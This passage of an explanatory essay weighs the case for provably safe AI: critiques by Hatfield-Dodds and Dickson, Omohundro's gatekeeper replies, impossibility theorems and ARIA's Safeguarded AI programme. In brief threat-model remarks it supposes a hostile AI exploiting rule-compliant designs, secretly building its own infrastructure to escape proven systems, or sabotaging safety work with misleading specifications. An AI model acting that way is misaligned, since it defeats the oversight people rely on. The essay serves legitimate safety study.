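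A capable AI makes this harder. If it searches for the best actions according to the model, it may favour those whose dangers the model leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of a similar problem with specifications, where a measure that normally tracks harm stops tracking it once an AI optimises for that measure.

### What would a safe DNA machine have to prove?

Nora Ammann, another of the framework's authors, writes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the most substantial critiques are an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Omohundro has replied to both.

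Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool that about a million developers use. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says he likes formal verification but thinks its advocates overclaim. He says of the world model, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather people worked directly on identifying which threats worry them and why.

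His main example is the proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove that whatever they make is safe for humans. He says this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson uses figures to make the same objection. In 2022, a leading simulation modelled 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take years to cause harm.

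Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark weren't proposing that a machine should work out which sequences are harmful. A biosafety board would approve a list, and the proof would show that the machine can't make anything else. The two versions need very different theorems:

The approved-list property requires every sequence the machine makes to be on the list. The biological safety property requires every sequence the machine makes to have a probability of at most ε of harming anyone.

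Engineers could plausibly prove the approved-list theorem because it is about a machine, whereas the theorem about biological safety needs a model of the human body. Omohundro's reply is convincing for the approved list, but it makes the proposal much narrower than the one in the 2023 paper, which described design software that would make only what was "provably safe for humans". Dalrymple and colleagues mention machines that can't make certain pathogens, but they also describe an AI that could verify whether any given sequence's risk is acceptably low.

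With an approved list, the board still has to decide what is safe, and someone might join harmless approved fragments into something dangerous. The list would still be a big improvement because, as Omohundro points out, people can buy a synthesis machine for a few thousand dollars with no controls on what it makes.

### Proofs about physical things

Dickson's broader objection is that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, but their proof covered only the code, not the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk, according to an analysis Dickson cites. Self-driving cars also use formal verification, but none comes with a proof that it won't crash.

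Omohundro answers that engineers already build reliable bridges without simulating every atom. They use design rules and know when those rules apply. An AI could design a bridge and supply a Lean proof that the design follows the rules, so nobody would have to trust the AI.

But the rules are meant for designers who want the bridge to stay up. A hostile AI could look for a design that follows every rule and still collapses, just as a saboteur could exploit the freedom that `CorrectSort` leaves. Omohundro agrees that today's engineering practice wouldn't withstand such an adversary, and wants more detailed models that include the possible attacks. His example is the Rowhammer attack, in which a program reads some memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells change. A proof that treats memory as perfect 0s and 1s doesn't cover this attack. A model with more physical detail could include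 it, but people have to know which details matter.

Dickson also doubts that anyone could collect enough data to start a realistic simulation. Scientists mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Omohundro replies that a proof doesn't always need a simulation. His example is a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass m, speed v and distance x from its resting point, and the spring has stiffness k, the total energy is:

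> E = ½mv² + ½kx²

Without friction, E never changes. Since ½mv² can't be negative, x can never exceed √(2E/k). If k is 100 newtons per metre and E is at most half a joule, the weight will always stay within 10 centimetres of its resting point. We can prove this without knowing its exact starting position or speed.

Engineers use the same idea to verify control systems. They look for a quantity that behaves like energy and show that the controller never lets it cross a limit. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann proposes using AI to find such quantities for much more complicated systems and a small trusted program to check them.

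It's much less clear that this could work for a system that includes people. A critic quoted alongside *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could build a model of human psychology that is guaranteed to include every possible reaction. For the pump, a model that covers a wide range of meals may be enough. But if the model used to verify a chatbot allows for every way people might react to a message, hardly any message will be provably harmless.

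"Harm" is hard to define too. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better one. Somebody has to choose that default. A pump that keeps a patient alive but leaves them feeling ill may count as harmful if the default is perfect health, but not if it is the patient's condition before treatment.

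Dalrymple and colleagues reject the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, accurate models must be possible. But an AI needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything the AI might do. They also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That's a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they could still be false.

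Even with a good model, the clinic has to know that the pump on a patient's arm is the one covered by the proof. Dickson thinks this would take continual, intrusive inspections, and that users of a chatbot on a distant server couldn't check it at all. Omohundro proposes hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering. Ammann's 2026 plan lists this as an open problem.

### Would verified software replace neural networks?

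Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a small modern neural network, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Researchers can simplify the problem by treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact, but he thinks that makes the conclusions irrelevant.

Omohundro agrees that verifying a large language model directly isn't practical. He would put a "gatekeeper" between the AI and the world. The AI would have to submit each proposed action with a proof that the action meets the specification, and the gatekeeper would check the proof before allowing the action. This solves the problem of the network's size, because nobody has to prove anything about the network. But the gatekeeper still needs a world model if the specification is about what happens to people.

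Tegmark prefers to replace the neural network with code. In his talk *Provably Safe AI* (2025), he conjectures that as networks become more intelligent, people will be able to extract a larger share of the networks' knowledge as verified code, so more capable AI might be easier to control. His group is working on a verified version of the messaging app Signal.

Hatfield-Dodds doubts that ordinary code will ever match neural networks at what they do best. If it doesn't, companies will keep using the networks for those tasks, and somebody will still have to make them safe. Signal doesn't test this doubt, because people wrote it as ordinary code. A better test would be verified code that recognises faces or holds a conversation as well as a neural network does.

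He also thinks that limiting AI to the role of a tool is unstable, because a user can ask it for the best next action, have a robot carry it out, and repeat. Omohundro agrees that turning a tool into an agent is easy, so he wants the robot itself to require a proof.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some researchers argue that provably safe AI is mathematically impossible. They usually start from Rice's theorem of 1953, which applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

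To see why, suppose someone had a perfect test for whether a program ever deletes the clinic's records. Take any program p that doesn't touch the records, and write a new one that runs p and then deletes them. The new program deletes the records exactly when p halts. The test would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

The theorem applies to a test that must answer yes or no for every possible program, assuming unlimited memory. A proof checker doesn't have to do this. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it satisfies `CorrectSort`, but Lean can check a proof that `sortByKey` does. The checker can reject any program that comes without a proof, even a safe one. When people bring up the halting problem, Omohundro replies that "we don't need to verify general software" because engineers can design systems to be easy to verify.

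*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) combines several such results, including Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Some safe AI systems may therefore have no proof of safety in a given formal system, but that doesn't prevent engineers from choosing a design that does have one.

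Real computers have finite memory, and a 2025 paper by Melo and colleagues argues that limiting AI to finite designs that always stop would avoid the problem. Gumbau Mezquita replies with Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide whether a statement is true of every finite structure. An algorithm can decide whether a statement is true of a single given finite structure, though it may take impractically long. He accepts that people could verify one fixed system at one moment.

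His main concern is AI that rewrites itself. He proves that no algorithm can always tell from a system's current safety certificate whether its next version will be safe, and concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can keep its certificate automatically. But developers could require each new version to come with its own proof before it runs. If the first version is safe and nothing else can run without a valid proof, every later version is safe by induction. This is consistent with the theorem, because the checker blocks any change that lacks a proof and doesn't have to predict which changes will be safe. Gumbau Mezquita counts proof-carrying code among the methods that sacrifice some generality, speed or exactness, so the disagreement is about how large that sacrifice would be.

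He also argues that anything able to supervise an AGI must itself be an AGI, which would need another supervisor. That may be true of a supervisor that has to judge the AGI's behaviour itself, but a proof checker can confirm a proof without being able to find one. Lean's kernel, for example, could not have found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge made with Claude, but it accepted that proof in November 2026.

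These theorems rule out a universal safety test, and they are a reason not to promise that every safe AI will have a proof of its safety. They don't rule out a provably safe insulin pump for the clinic. The main obstacle to proving the pump safe is still the model of the patient.

### A British programme changes course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the most direct attempt to build guaranteed safe AI. When its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024, it aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

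In November 2025, ARIA cancelled this plan's work on training AI models and moved the £18 million set aside for that work to verification tools. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in the new plan of May 2026 that ARIA made the change because AI had improved faster than it expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient.

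The tools are for large teams of AI agents that write models, specifications and proofs together. One proposal is a database that accepts a theorem only if its proof passes checking. Another part of the programme will help people examine the specifications and assumptions. The programme also funds research on how groups of people can agree on acceptable risks.

The first applications are in cybersecurity. Ammann cites an earlier US defence programme, HACMS, in which a helicopter and other systems with verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. The current programme aims to move on to power grids, transport and medical devices before it ends in late 2027.

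ARIA doesn't list a failure to model the world among its reasons for the change, so the change doesn't prove Dickson right. But ARIA is now putting first the kind of problem on which he and Omohundro mostly agree. A specification for secure software can describe files, messages and passwords, and rarely needs a model of the human body. Its model of the hardware can still leave out something important, as Rowhammer shows, but engineers can study a chip much more closely than a society.

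Ammann also admits that the programme depends partly on how well other safety research goes. The proofs let people use an AI's work without trusting the AI blindly, but how much the AI helps will depend on how reliable and steerable it is. An AI could deliberately undermine the project by writing misleading specifications or doing poor work.

### Where the two sides still part

Dickson and Omohundro both expected AI to get better at proving theorems, but they disagreed about how much that would help. Omohundro quoted experts who predicted that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and AI has done much better than that. Dickson argued that the harder parts were modelling the world and gathering data, and that AI might not help enough with these until it was already dangerous. AI's success at mathematics doesn't resolve this concern, because the clinic can't learn from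 a proof how its patients respond to insulin.

They also disagree about whether secure infrastructure would be enough. Omohundro says he focuses on protecting computers, cryptography and other infrastructure from attacks by AI. One reader of *Provably Safe AI*, his 2024 essay with Ben Goldhaber, objected that proving the correctness of things like voting software was feasible but left dangers like AI-designed bioweapons unaddressed. An AI might also avoid the protected infrastructure by secretly building its own, which Omohundro calls a potentially huge problem. His intended end state requires every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thinks the period before that would be the most dangerous.

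Such an arrangement would need nearly every government and chipmaker to take part, and ARIA has already become less hopeful about a much more modest agreement. Tegmark and Omohundro would reply that human survival is worth enormous expense and inconvenience. Even if they are right, a country that joins still has to find out whether the others are running unproved AI in places it can't inspect.

The deepest disagreement is about what to do when no proof is available. Omohundro thinks that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, because a powerful enough AI will find its flaws. The soundness bugs that AI found in Lean's kernel in 2026 support his view, since years of ordinary use hadn't exposed them. Hatfield-Dodds would use proofs as one method among several and put more effort into studying particular threats. For the insulin pump, the clinic can require a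 proof that the software never exceeds the maximum dose a doctor has set, and also use clinical trials and monitoring to find out whether that maximum is safe. The proof doesn't need a model of the patient. Nobody has yet proposed a similarly simple limit for an AI that talks to millions of people.
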